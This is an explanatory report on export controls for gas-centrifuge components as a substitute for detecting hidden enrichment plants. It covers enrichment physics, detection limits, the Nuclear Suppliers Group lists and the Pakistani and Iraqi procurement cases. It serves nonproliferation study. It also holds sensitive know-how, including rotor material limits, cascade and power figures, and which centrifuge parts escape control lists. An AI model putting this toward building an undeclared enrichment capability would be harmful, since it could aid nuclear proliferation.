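# Export Controls on Centrifuge Components as a Substitute for Detecting Enrichment Plants

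## Gas centrifuges and why their plants are hard to find

Export controls on centrifuge components require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain parts and materials for gas centrifuges abroad. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Centrifuges are now the main way to enrich uranium for power reactors, and several states have used them to pursue nuclear weapons. The main exporting governments coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which keeps one list of items made for nuclear use and another of industrial goods that also have a significant nuclear use. These controls matter more for centrifuges than for most nuclear technology because a centrifuge plant can be small enough to escape notice.

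### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. These are isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ in weight. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the only one of the two that readily splits when a slow neutron strikes it. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Uranium metal below 10 per cent cannot be made to explode, according to *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983), and weapon-grade material is around 90 per cent.

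The two isotopes react almost identically, so ordinary chemistry is little help in separating them. Enrichment plants mostly rely on their difference in weight, which is a little over 1 per cent. They first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when warmed. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two hexafluoride molecules comes from the uranium.

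In a centrifuge this gas fills the rotor, a thin-walled spinning tube. The spin presses the gas against the wall, where the heavier molecules become slightly more concentrated than the lighter ones. Gas circulating up and down the tube multiplies this separation, carrying the lighter isotope towards the top and the heavier towards the bottom, and scoops at each end draw off the two streams. A motor drives the rotor, bearings hold it steady, and an outer casing keeps it in a vacuum. A machine's maximum output rises in proportion to the rotor's length and, in theory, with the fourth power of its wall speed, though in practice the dependence is closer to the square (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). The speed a rotor can withstand depends on the strength of its material relative to its density. Designers therefore want rotors that are strong,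 light and long, and much of the history of the controls concerns the few materials and parts that make such rotors possible.

A single centrifuge cannot produce both a useful enrichment and a useful quantity, so engineers pipe many of them into a cascade, in which each stage further enriches the product of the one before. Adding stages raises the enrichment, while adding machines in parallel within a stage raises the flow.

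The standard measure of what a machine or a plant achieves is the separative work unit, or SWU. It is a measure of sorting, and electricity does not enter into it. If a plant takes in a mass $F$ of feed and turns out a mass $P$ of product and $W$ of waste, the separative work is

$$\Delta U = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

where each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream and $V(x) = (2x-1)\ln[x/(1-x)]$. The function $V$ is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as material approaches purity in either direction, so a plant earns credit for cleaning up its waste as well as its product. On Krass's figures, a kilogram of 3 per cent reactor fuel takes 5.4 kg of natural uranium and about 4 SWU. A kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes 173 kg and 226 SWU, if the waste still holds 0.2 per cent. Individual machines differ enormously in what they contribute, from 1 to 3 SWU a year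 for Pakistan's first model to about 300 for the large American design.

### Oak Ridge and the cafeteria

Before the centrifuge, governments relied on gaseous diffusion, which pumps the same hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. The lighter molecules move about 0.4 per cent faster on average, so they reach the pores more often and slightly more of them pass through. The United States built the first such plant, K-25, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War.

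In a 2014 article quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in centrifuge proliferation, compared the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge with a centrifuge plant. Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. The Atomic Heritage Foundation gives 9,000 employees in three shifts, perhaps for a different date, but nobody disputes the plant's scale. Krass describes a U-shaped row of 54 connected four-storey buildings, for which the builders moved almost three million cubic yards of earth. By the 1960s, Kemp wrote, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and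 in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

A comparison at equal output is fairer to diffusion, since K-25 served a national weapons programme. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, estimates that 1,000 of Pakistan's second-generation P-2 centrifuges would provide 5,000 SWU a year and yield 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly a bomb's worth. (Krass's 226 SWU per kilogram would give 22 kg, but a plant that leaves a little more uranium-235 in its waste gets more product from the same work.) Habib allows 200 watts for each machine, or 200 kW for the plant, which comes to about 350 kWh per SWU. The usual round figure for diffusion is 2,400 kWh. That is consistent with Krass, who puts the calutron, a wartime rival that separated isotopes with magnets, at 3,800 kWh and diffusion somewhere below it.

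| Method, at 5,000 SWU a year | kWh per SWU | Electricity per year | Continuous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 | 12 million kWh | about 1.4 MW |
| P-2 centrifuges, on Habib's figures | about 350 | 1.75 million kWh | 200 kW |
| More efficient centrifuges | 100 | 0.5 million kWh | just under 60 kW |

A diffusion plant that draws only 1.4 MW is not a practical option. If it were, a government might hope to hide it too, because many factories draw more power than that.

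The reason is the number of stages. Wood and colleagues put the separation factor of a diffusion stage, roughly the amount by which it can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, at no more than 1.004. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for about every 138 of uranium-238, while 90 per cent enriched uranium has nine for every one. The ratio must therefore rise about 1,240-fold, which takes close to 1,800 stages in series at a factor of 1.004. Krass accounts for the gas losing uranium-235 as it diffuses, which lowers the maximum factor to just under 1.003 and raises the number of stages to about 2,400. A cascade of first-generation centrifuges needs 30 to 40 stages.

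The number of stages depends on how well each one separates and how pure the product must be, not on how much product the owner wants. A diffusion plant meant for one bomb a year therefore needs as long a chain of pumps and barriers as one meant for fifty, and the whole chain has to work before any weapon-grade uranium comes out. Because the gain per stage is small, each stage must also handle a very large flow of gas to yield a little product. The chain takes weeks or longer to fill and settle, while a centrifuge cascade can settle in minutes. A 1960 study by an American contractor, one of several early studies to warn of hidden plants, allowed 4 MW for a small centrifuge plant and hundreds of megawatts, perhaps thousands, for diffusion (recounted in National Security Archive, 2012). The 4 MW figure now looks high, but the contrast with diffusion still holds.

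### What a sensor would have to pick up

Infrared imaging from above cannot pick out a typical centrifuge plant by its heat. Wood and colleagues estimate that such a plant uses about 160 watts per square metre of floor, comparable to a building where people prepare food, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. Habib's example uses more power, at 200 kW on 500 square metres, but the resulting 400 watts per square metre is still a twenty-fifth of the diffusion figure.

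Ordinary satellite photographs are much more useful for studying a known enrichment plant than for finding one, because the building can look like any other light industry. Habib notes that images with one-metre resolution show the production areas at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment site, clearly enough to estimate the scale of the work. Iran's plant at Natanz came to public attention in 2002 because an Iranian opposition group disclosed it, more than 15 years after the programme began.

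Air sampling is difficult because most of the pipework in a centrifuge plant runs below atmospheric pressure. When a joint fails, air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. Wood and colleagues judge that the escaping traces are impossible to detect beyond a few kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, could in principle collect air, soil and water samples across a whole region, but the cost rises steeply with the area. Cheaper schemes sample only selected places and leave gaps.

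Habib's own contribution was to test a less familiar signal, the magnetic field from the centrifuge motors. Habib built a simple model of the field, checked it against measurements on a small computer-fan motor and scaled it up to a plant of 1,000 machines, with lightning as the background noise. Under favourable assumptions, a receiver could detect the plant from half a kilometre to three kilometres away. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, the range grows only slowly as instruments improve, and Habib concluded that this method cannot detect plants at long range.

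These methods all work best when the searcher already knows roughly where to look. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a 2016 review, found that no robust system for sensing hidden nuclear work had yet been deployed, and attributed this to cost, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals. Centrifuge plants can still be discovered, as Natanz was, through people rather than instruments. But a government cannot control when someone will defect or leak information, and it cannot know how many plants exist that no one has revealed.

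The IAEA uses a system of inspection and accounting, called safeguards, to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards work mainly at the sites a state has declared, so a secret centrifuge plant is, as Kemp points out, a loophole.

### How the machine spread

The American physicist Jesse Beams used a centrifuge to separate chlorine isotopes in 1934, but the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, gave up on the method because its machines soon broke down. The Soviet Union made it work after the war with the help of German and Austrian prisoners. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, introduced a reliable combination of pivot and magnetic bearing. American officials debriefed him after his release in 1956, and from 1958 to 1960 he reproduced the machine at the University of Virginia. His design was far simpler than anything then being developed in the United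 States or Germany. His work contributed to a new generation of European centrifuges, and in 1971 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, a consortium to enrich uranium only for reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. India's nuclear test of 1974 then spurred A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, to copy its centrifuge designs. He took them back to Pakistan and used them, along with his contacts in European industry, to build an enrichment plant.

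### Withholding the parts and watching them

Khan had stolen the designs, but Pakistan still had to buy much of the equipment from abroad, which gave supplier governments some leverage. They could hardly abolish the centrifuge, because it is the cheapest way to make reactor fuel and any state with a nuclear power programme can claim a reason to own one. A single large reactor needs about 110,000 SWU a year, some 22 times the output of the small weapons plant in Habib's example. But a hidden plant with 1,000 centrifuges needs 1,000 rotors and the motors, bearings and electrical supplies to go with them. A state that cannot make these at home has to order them from foreign firms, and the orders pass through factories, banks and customs offices that governments can reach. Governments that cannot find the plant may therefore still be able to watch and restrict the supply of its parts.

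Governments can restrict purchases of centrifuge parts to deny them to a buyer, or watch purchases to detect a programme. Denial succeeds when the buyer can find nothing as good elsewhere, and its success is measured in machines never built or years lost. Detection can succeed even when the goods arrive, as long as the attempt to buy them alerts some government to a programme it would otherwise have missed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* treats purchases as a means of detection, listing special aluminium alloys, very strong steels, magnets, vacuum valves and precision machine tools among the goods whose secret purchase may point to a centrifuge programme.

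One licence application can serve both denial and detection, since an official who refuses it also learns who asked. But the two aims often conflict. A government that lets a shipment through to trace the customer gives up denial, at least for that shipment. If it blocks the shipment, it may warn the buyer, who can then switch to a less visible supplier or start making the part at home, and the government loses track of them. The best items to control also differ, because denial requires a part that few firms can make and that a programme cannot easily replace, while detection requires one with few innocent customers, so that an order stands out. A strong steel with a large market in aerospace may be hard to do without and still reveal very little about the buyer.

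Both jobs depend on the buyer needing to import. American policy towards North Korea relied on that assumption in two ways, according to an MIT News account of research on the country's weapons programmes. Intelligence agencies judged progress largely by counting the imports of tools and materials they could observe, while policymakers focused on stopping those imports. Both assumed that North Korea could not do advanced engineering itself, and the researchers' findings suggested that this view might need correcting. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, goes much further and argues that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials.

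## How the trigger list and the dual-use list work

A company that wants to export centrifuge parts applies to its own government, not to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group is an informal arrangement among 48 governments, which agree on two lists of items and on conditions for exporting them, and apply these through national law. The trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, and the dual-use list covers industrial goods. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates exports of nuclear equipment, the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods, and the Department of Energy regulates transfers of nuclear technology and assistance.

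### An order for rotor tubes

Suppose a company in a state without nuclear weapons orders several hundred rotor tubes for an enrichment plant. Officials reviewing the export application must decide whether the tubes are "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium. The phrase comes from Article III.2 of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. Parties to the treaty may supply such equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if IAEA safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. The trigger list is so named because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards.

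This test depends on what an item is for, and no list could include everything that meets it. The group calls the trigger list illustrative in its guide to the rules, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). An annex gives examples in enough detail for officials to recognise the parts. For instance, the centrifuge entries in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994) describe rotor tubes by their dimensions and their material's strength-to-density ratio.

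The stationary parts of a centrifuge are harder to tell apart from ordinary engineering parts. According to a note in the 1994 text, they are not difficult to make and need no unusual materials, but a centrifuge plant needs so many of them that the quantity ordered can be an important sign of what the buyer intends. Officials trying to determine what a part is for should therefore look at the size of the order as well as the drawing.

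Once officials have decided that the tubes belong on the trigger list, they must check that the buyer's state has a full-scope safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, not just the material that will pass through the tubes. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, count 182 states with such an agreement, so this condition rules out very few buyers. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, enrichment equipment must meet further conditions, such as an additional protocol in the receiving country. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for nuclear work the state has not declared. This makes it the more useful requirement for centrifuges, which are easy to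 hide. Only 142 of the 182 states had one in force at the end of 2024.

The buyer's government must also formally assure the supplier's government that the tubes will not contribute to a nuclear explosive, that it will protect them physically and that safeguards will apply. It must also promise not to transfer enrichment equipment to a third country without the supplier's consent. Even if all the paperwork is complete, the exporting government should refuse the licence unless it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The group added this principle in 1994 for the rare cases in which membership of the NPT does not guarantee that a state will comply with the treaty.

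### An order for a machine

The same buyer might instead make its own rotors and order a flow-forming machine, which shapes metal into thin-walled tubes. Aerospace firms also use these machines, and the group holds that a dual-use item is, by definition, not "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. The machine therefore falls under the dual-use list, which works differently.

The dual-use list is definitive, meaning that an item either matches an entry or does not. The group words the entries narrowly to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". A significant item would make a major contribution to a nuclear weapon or to fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. The group's guide does not define "controllable", but the word presumably excludes goods too common or too hard to describe for a licence requirement to work.

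Many entries define items by measurements. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), a machine tool and the measuring instruments must stay at the same temperature for 12 hours before the tool's accuracy is tested. Officials in two countries should then reach the same answer about whether a machine is listed, though agreement is much less certain when they have to judge its purpose. The drawback is that the list does not cover a machine just outside the limits.

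Safeguards are little help once the machine has left the country, because IAEA inspectors verify nuclear material and an aerospace factory has none. Officials therefore have to judge the risk in advance. Under the guidelines, they should refuse the export if the machine is for use in a nuclear explosive or in unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work, which includes a secret enrichment plant, or if there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion" to either.

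Under the guidelines, officials should consider the buyer's country, including its treaty commitments, safeguards and export controls. They should also ask whether the machine suits the stated use and whether that use makes sense for this customer. A record of secret purchasing or an earlier refusal counts against the buyer. Before approving the sale, officials should obtain an end-user statement giving the machine's use and location, and an assurance that neither the machine nor any replica will be used for nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work. If the buyer's country does not follow the group's guidelines, they should also secure a right of consent over any resale to a third country.

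A purchasing agent for a secret programme can lie in all of these papers. They are still of some use because they commit the buyer to a particular place and purpose that officials can check, and a false answer may later expose the programme.

### After a refusal

If the government refuses to license the machine, it notifies the rest of the group. Another participant that receives an application for such an item should then consult the refusing government before approving the sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a refusal might only shift the order to a foreign competitor, and the buyer would still get the machine. The duty is only to consult, so a government that has heard the objection and disagrees can still grant the licence.

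The notifications also help with detection. Up to 47 other governments learn from each one that a particular buyer tried to obtain a particular item, and several notifications together may show a pattern that no single licensing office would notice. However, if a purchase arouses no suspicion, no government refuses it, and so none sends a notification.

According to the group's guide, which the IAEA published, participants have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The guide gives no figures to support this. If the claim is right, the system rarely interferes with ordinary trade, but the claim does not show how many harmful orders officials have approved.

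### From secrecy to lists

American officials tried to restrict the spread of centrifuges long before any export control list covered them. In 1954 Brazil sought to buy three small centrifuges from Sartorius-Werke, a firm in occupied West Germany. The machines would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, but the State Department considered the sale contrary to American interests, and the Allied occupation authorities rejected it that November. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), which draws on declassified documents, recounts that Brazil got its centrifuges soon after the occupation ended, once West Germany could make its own decisions.

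By 1960 the technology looked much more dangerous. Officials of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, told colleagues that 20 countries could build a plant making 500 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Secretary of State Christian Herter and the commission's chairman, John McCone, tried to persuade West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to keep new centrifuge research secret. German officials worried that secrecy would make peaceful research look like a weapons project, and they were furious when an American trade publication got hold of the story. They still went ahead, and by early 1961 the four governments had what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement".

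Nobody involved seems to have expected secrecy to last. British experts pointed out that published information was already enough to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still make bomb material. The Dutch scientist Jacob Kistemaker thought unpublished know-how might be what was worth protecting. McCone told a congressional committee that controlling the secret might prove almost impossible but was "worth trying". The Americans did restrict access, and late in 1966 only 495 of them held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But after Khan's theft in the 1970s the designs could no longer be contained, and supplier governments that wanted to slow the centrifuge's spread had to pay more attention to equipment.

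The NPT came into force in 1970 without defining equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They produced the first trigger list, which the IAEA published in September 1974. The Zangger Committee (2026) sets three conditions for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty: the buyer must not divert the nuclear material to explosives, must accept safeguards on what it receives, and must not re-export listed items to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards too.

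British officials had worked to keep the list as short as possible, favouring items that were easy to identify and essential to a reactor, according to a Foreign Office paper catalogued as *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023). The committee's members also knew that the ban on re-export had weaknesses. *Page 83 from FCO 177-95* (2023), a later letter in the Foreign Office files, acknowledged that suppliers had no sure way to enforce the ban and that some recipients might lack the export controls to comply.

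India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that a state could turn technology it had received for peaceful purposes into an explosive. Seven suppliers began meeting in London the next year: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. France had not joined the NPT, so the talks included a supplier that the Zangger Committee could not. The London group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 it published guidelines with a trigger list based on the committee's work. The group was then inactive until 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place.

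Pakistan was building its enrichment plant during these years, and suppliers took up the problem in the Zangger Committee instead. The committee had added a few specific items of enrichment equipment to its list in December 1978, and it added detailed centrifuge entries in February 1984, ten years after the first list appeared. British papers appear to record the talks behind the 1984 change. A briefing for one meeting, *Pages 55-56 from FCO 151_47* (2023), identifies Pakistan's secret centrifuge plant as the origin of the effort.

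Switzerland, Italy, Belgium and Japan accepted the political need for the new controls but questioned whether Article III.2 gave them a legal basis, according to the account of another meeting in *Pages 38-39 from FCO 151_47* (2023). The more ordinary a component is, the harder it is to argue that it was designed especially for nuclear work. The choice of forum was partly meant to avoid attention. In a confidential paper, *Pages 34-35 from FCO 96_1386* (2023), a British official argued that because the committee met regularly in Vienna, one more meeting would attract less publicity than a session of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The official suggested first settling the proposal with interested countries, then persuading the others to accept it unamended. The largest expansion of the enrichment entries came in April 1994.

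A longer trigger list did not stop buyers from making the listed parts at home. Iraq, an NPT party, had bought industrial goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the trigger list. The suppliers responded at a 1992 meeting in Warsaw by adopting the dual-use list and the system of refusal notifications. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply for trigger-list items.

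Any list of exact specifications leaves something out, as the suppliers knew from the frequency converters Pakistan ordered from Britain in 1978. In 2004 the group therefore adopted a catch-all control. Under it, governments should require a licence for an item on neither list if it is, or may be, intended for a "nuclear explosive activity". The rule turns on what someone knows or suspects about the buyer, so it depends heavily on intelligence and on exporters who report odd enquiries.

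The catch-all also covers fewer uses than the rules for listed dual-use goods. Those rules apply to both nuclear explosives and unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work, which the guidelines define separately, while the catch-all refers only to explosives. A secret enrichment plant clearly falls under unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work, but officials would have to connect it to a weapon to apply the catch-all to an unlisted part for it. Many would readily make that connection, and any government may adopt a broader rule, but the common minimum leaves room for argument over the kind of plant that is hardest to find. The group also encourages governments to share information about catch-all refusals but does not require it.

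### What the rules leave to each government

Neither list has legal force until a government puts it into national law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to maintain export controls on nuclear-related goods, but it does not require them to adopt these lists. Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have no obligation to it. China was outside the group in 1995, when a Chinese company sold ring magnets to Pakistan, but has since joined.

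Each government in the group decides on its own applications, and when two governments disagree, they have no collective ruling to appeal to. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the group's documents, and the United States runs its information-sharing system.

Participating governments change the guidelines and lists by consensus, so any one of them can block an amendment. Many developing states regard the group as a cartel that denies them technology to which the NPT entitles them, and Maletta and colleagues describe China as the participant closest to that view. China has sponsored three UN resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses, which the General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024.

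The participants can also loosen a rule by consensus. In 2008 they agreed to permit nuclear exports to India's safeguarded civilian facilities, although India does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. An earlier Indian nuclear test had led to the group's creation, and Pakistan has long complained that India receives special treatment.

The IAEA published the current texts on 21 April 2026, the trigger-list guidelines as INFCIRC/254/Rev.15/Part 1 and the dual-use guidelines as INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2. They incorporate changes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to its presentation at the NPT review conference in May (Nuclear Suppliers Group 2026). The 2025 change described there concerned turboexpanders, which cool gas by expanding it, and did not affect the centrifuge entries. The wording quoted here comes from the July 2023 dual-use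 guidelines, which have the same ten paragraphs, in the same order, as the presentation's outline. The Zangger Committee, with 39 members, still keeps its own trigger list, but most of the technical work on the lists has moved to the larger Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The group announces amendments every year and sends them to the IAEA for publication every three years. Each government may act on either date, so a newly listed item could need a licence in one supplier country well before it needs one in another.

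The dual-use list has a more basic gap in its coverage of parts. The trigger list names many centrifuge components individually, but the dual-use list mostly describes materials and whole machines, which can be shipped in pieces. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states in its 2023 text that shipments of component parts should not defeat the controls, and that each government will do what it can to prevent this. It also says governments will "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts" that all suppliers could use. More than thirty years after the list appeared, they had not found one, so a firm in one country may need a licence for a part that a competitor elsewhere can ship without one.

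## Rotors: maraging steel, aluminium, carbon fibre and bellows

The stationary parts of a centrifuge are fairly easy to make, so a government that wants to delay a centrifuge programme gains more by controlling the rotor. A rotor has to spin for years at close to the highest speed its material can withstand, and few materials can withstand a high enough speed. The trigger list covers finished rotors and the bellows that join their sections. The dual-use list covers the metals and fibres used to make these parts and the machines that shape them.

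### How fast a rotor can spin

The wall of a spinning tube is under tension all the way round. Each small piece of it would fly off in a straight line if the neighbouring pieces did not pull it inwards, and this pull stretches the material. In a thin-walled tube the resulting stress equals the density of the material times the square of the wall speed. The wall fails when that stress exceeds the material's strength, so the highest possible wall speed is

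$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\sigma/\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the tensile strength, meaning the stress at which the material pulls apart, and $\rho$ is the density. The diameter does not appear in the formula. A wider tube needs fewer revolutions per minute to reach a given wall speed, but it fails at the same wall speed as a narrow one.

The published control lists set strength thresholds that can be used in this formula. The threshold for aluminium alloys is 460 megapascals (MPa). These alloys weigh about 2,800 kg per cubic metre, so a tube that just met the threshold would fail at about 405 metres per second. For maraging steel, a very strong nickel-alloy steel, the threshold is 1,950 MPa. The steel is more than four times as strong as the aluminium but nearly three times as dense, so its limit is about 494 metres per second. Ordinary structural steel, with a strength of perhaps 400 MPa and almost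 the same density as maraging steel, would fail at less than half that speed.

These are idealised upper limits. A working rotor has to stay below them because real metal has flaws and slowly stretches under constant load. Gernot Zippe moved to maraging steel partly to reduce this stretching, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The American version of the trigger list, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes as *Appendix B to Part 110*, describes centrifuge rotors as having wall speeds of about 300 metres per second or more.

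The steel's speed limit is only 22 per cent higher than the aluminium's, but output rises faster than speed. In practice, output rises roughly with the square of speed, so a steel rotor at its limit would do nearly 50 per cent more work than an aluminium one of the same length. If output rose with the fourth power of speed, as in theory, the steel rotor would do more than twice as much work.

Carbon fibre can outperform both metals because it is stronger than steel and lighter than aluminium. The main stress in a spinning tube runs around its circumference, and a manufacturer can lay most of the fibres in that direction, whereas a metal tube has strength in directions where it needs much less. The resin that binds the fibres adds weight but little strength, so the finished tube performs less well than the fibre alone would, though it can still spin faster than a maraging steel one. Urenco's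 first aluminium and steel machines produced 1 SWU a year or less. By 2004 its carbon fibre machines were approaching 100, partly because their rotors were longer.

### Bellows, and two seizures

Making a rotor longer raises its output without raising the wall speed. But at certain speeds a long rotor bends and vibrates, which can destroy it. A short rotor can run below the first of these speeds, while a long one has to pass through one or more of them as it accelerates. Bellows are flexible rings or corrugations that join short sections into a long rotor that can pass through these speeds undamaged. Zippe's team in the Soviet Union had learned to do this by 1952, and ran six three-metre machines for more than 1,000 hours.

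Ordinary metal bellows are common in pipework and valves. The trigger list covers a much narrower type, made from one of the strong rotor materials, with a wall no more than 3 mm thick and a diameter between 75 and 650 mm. Few customers outside enrichment would want thousands of these, so even an official who knows little about centrifuges has reason to question a large order.

Pakistan ordered 10,000 centrifuge bellows in France from a company called Calorstat. *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981), a memorandum from the American arms control agency, records that the United States gave the French government information about the order between February and April 1979. The French then prevented Calorstat from shipping 9,000 of the bellows. This was one result of a wider American campaign of demarches, which are formal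 diplomatic requests, here usually to stop a sale.

The memorandum does not say what became of the other 1,000 bellows, which had presumably already left. A two-section rotor needs one bellows and a four-section rotor needs three, and the early Urenco designs included both kinds. The full order would therefore have supplied about 3,300 to 10,000 centrifuges, and the missing 1,000 bellows about 330 to 1,000. A thousand good two-section machines would be enough for the small weapons plant in Habib's example, so stopping nine-tenths of an order does not necessarily reduce the danger in proportion. However, some bellows would fail, and Pakistan would still have needed every other part.

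Two years later the Swiss government, also acting on American information, seized about 500 centrifuge rotors and associated equipment as they were being prepared for shipment through Frankfurt. The rotors were the first instalment of an order for about 6,500. Pakistan's first centrifuge model produced 1 to 3 SWU a year, so the full order would have given it between 6,500 and 19,500 SWU a year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western intelligence agencies credited Pakistan with 9,000 to 15,000 SWU before 1992, so it evidently got rotors another way. But foreign governments could tell from the order roughly how large a plant Pakistan wanted, years before it had one.

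Neither case was a routine licence refusal. Most American requests in these years concerned goods that the recipients' export commitments did not clearly cover, and the Zangger Committee added the detailed centrifuge entries to its list only in 1984. The NRC's *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards* (2014) brought the American rules into line with a revised trigger list, which describes rotors and bellows by their dimensions and material. Officials now have a clearer legal basis for refusing exports of these parts, but they still have to know that someone is trying to buy them.

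### Materials and machines with other customers

The same range of diameters, 75 to 650 mm, recurs across the dual-use entries for rotor-making equipment, and the suppliers associate tubes of these sizes with centrifuges. The table simplifies the entries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2023 text and adds each item's main civilian uses.

| Item | What the dual-use list covers | Civilian trade |
|---|---|---|
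| Aluminium alloy | Strength of 460 MPa or more, in tubes or solid cylinders over 75 mm across | Aircraft parts, sports equipment |
| Maraging steel | Strength of 1,950 MPa or more, unless every dimension is 75 mm or less | Aerospace parts, moulds and dies |
| Carbon, aramid and glass fibres | High strength or stiffness for their weight; glass must have both | Aircraft, sports goods, protective clothing |
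| Composite tubes | Inside diameter of 75 to 650 mm, wall of 12 mm or less, made with listed carbon or aramid fibre | Drive shafts, industrial rollers |
| Flow-forming machines | Three or more rollers, and able to take computer control | Wheel rims, gas cylinders, aerospace casings |
| Filament-winding machines | Computer-coordinated winding of tubes 75 to 650 mm across and at least 300 mm long | Pressure vessels, pipes |
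| Balancing machines | Certain machines for rotors or rotor parts of 0.9 to 23 kg | Turbines, pumps, compressors |
| Rotor assembly and straightening equipment, bellows dies | Equipment for centrifuge rotor sections, or for thin bellows of rotor size | Very little |

The equipment in the last row is the easiest to control because hardly anyone outside centrifuge manufacturing wants it. For the other items, the suppliers had to choose limits that catch goods suitable for a centrifuge without requiring a licence for every aircraft part and bicycle frame. The metals entries cover material "capable of" the listed strength before or after heat treatment. This matters most for maraging steel, which leaves the mill fairly soft and gains its full strength only when heated. An entry based only on strength at the time of sale would miss much of the trade.

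Numerical limits work quite well for balancing machines. Power stations and airlines also use these machines, because any fast-spinning rotor needs balancing, but most of their rotors are far heavier than a centrifuge's. In 2002 an Iraqi state company ordered a balancing machine that could handle parts weighing hundreds of kilograms and turned at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The United Nations restrictions on Iraq applied to machines for rotors of 0.9 to 23 kg, and covered one type only if its balancing speed was above 5,000 rpm. The American-led Iraq Survey Group (ISG) searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. ISG's *Nuclear*, a chapter published in 2004, concluded that the equipment the company had ordered did not appear capable of supporting centrifuge work, although using it would have maintained relevant skills.

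Filament-winding machines are harder to sort by size. In 2001 and 2002 Iraq was refurbishing one and planning another, apparently for missile parts. The machines could make nothing narrower than 500 mm, while Iraq's earlier carbon fibre centrifuge rotor had been about 145 mm across. ISG took the difference as a sign that the machines were for missiles. But 500 mm is within the range controlled by the dual-use list, because other centrifuge designs are wider than Iraq's. A licensing officer would therefore have to find out what the customer meant to make with such a machine.

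### What Iraq bought

Iraq tested the rules of the 1980s thoroughly. It turned to secret enrichment after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, the method used in wartime calutrons. Serious work on centrifuges began in August 1987, when a group that had been studying gaseous diffusion moved to Rashdiya, in Baghdad. Its engineers first tried to build a Jesse Beams-type centrifuge, but could not make the parts precisely enough. *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s*, an Institute for Science and International Security case study on exportcontrols.info, attributes this to poor machine tools, weak quality control and inexperience.

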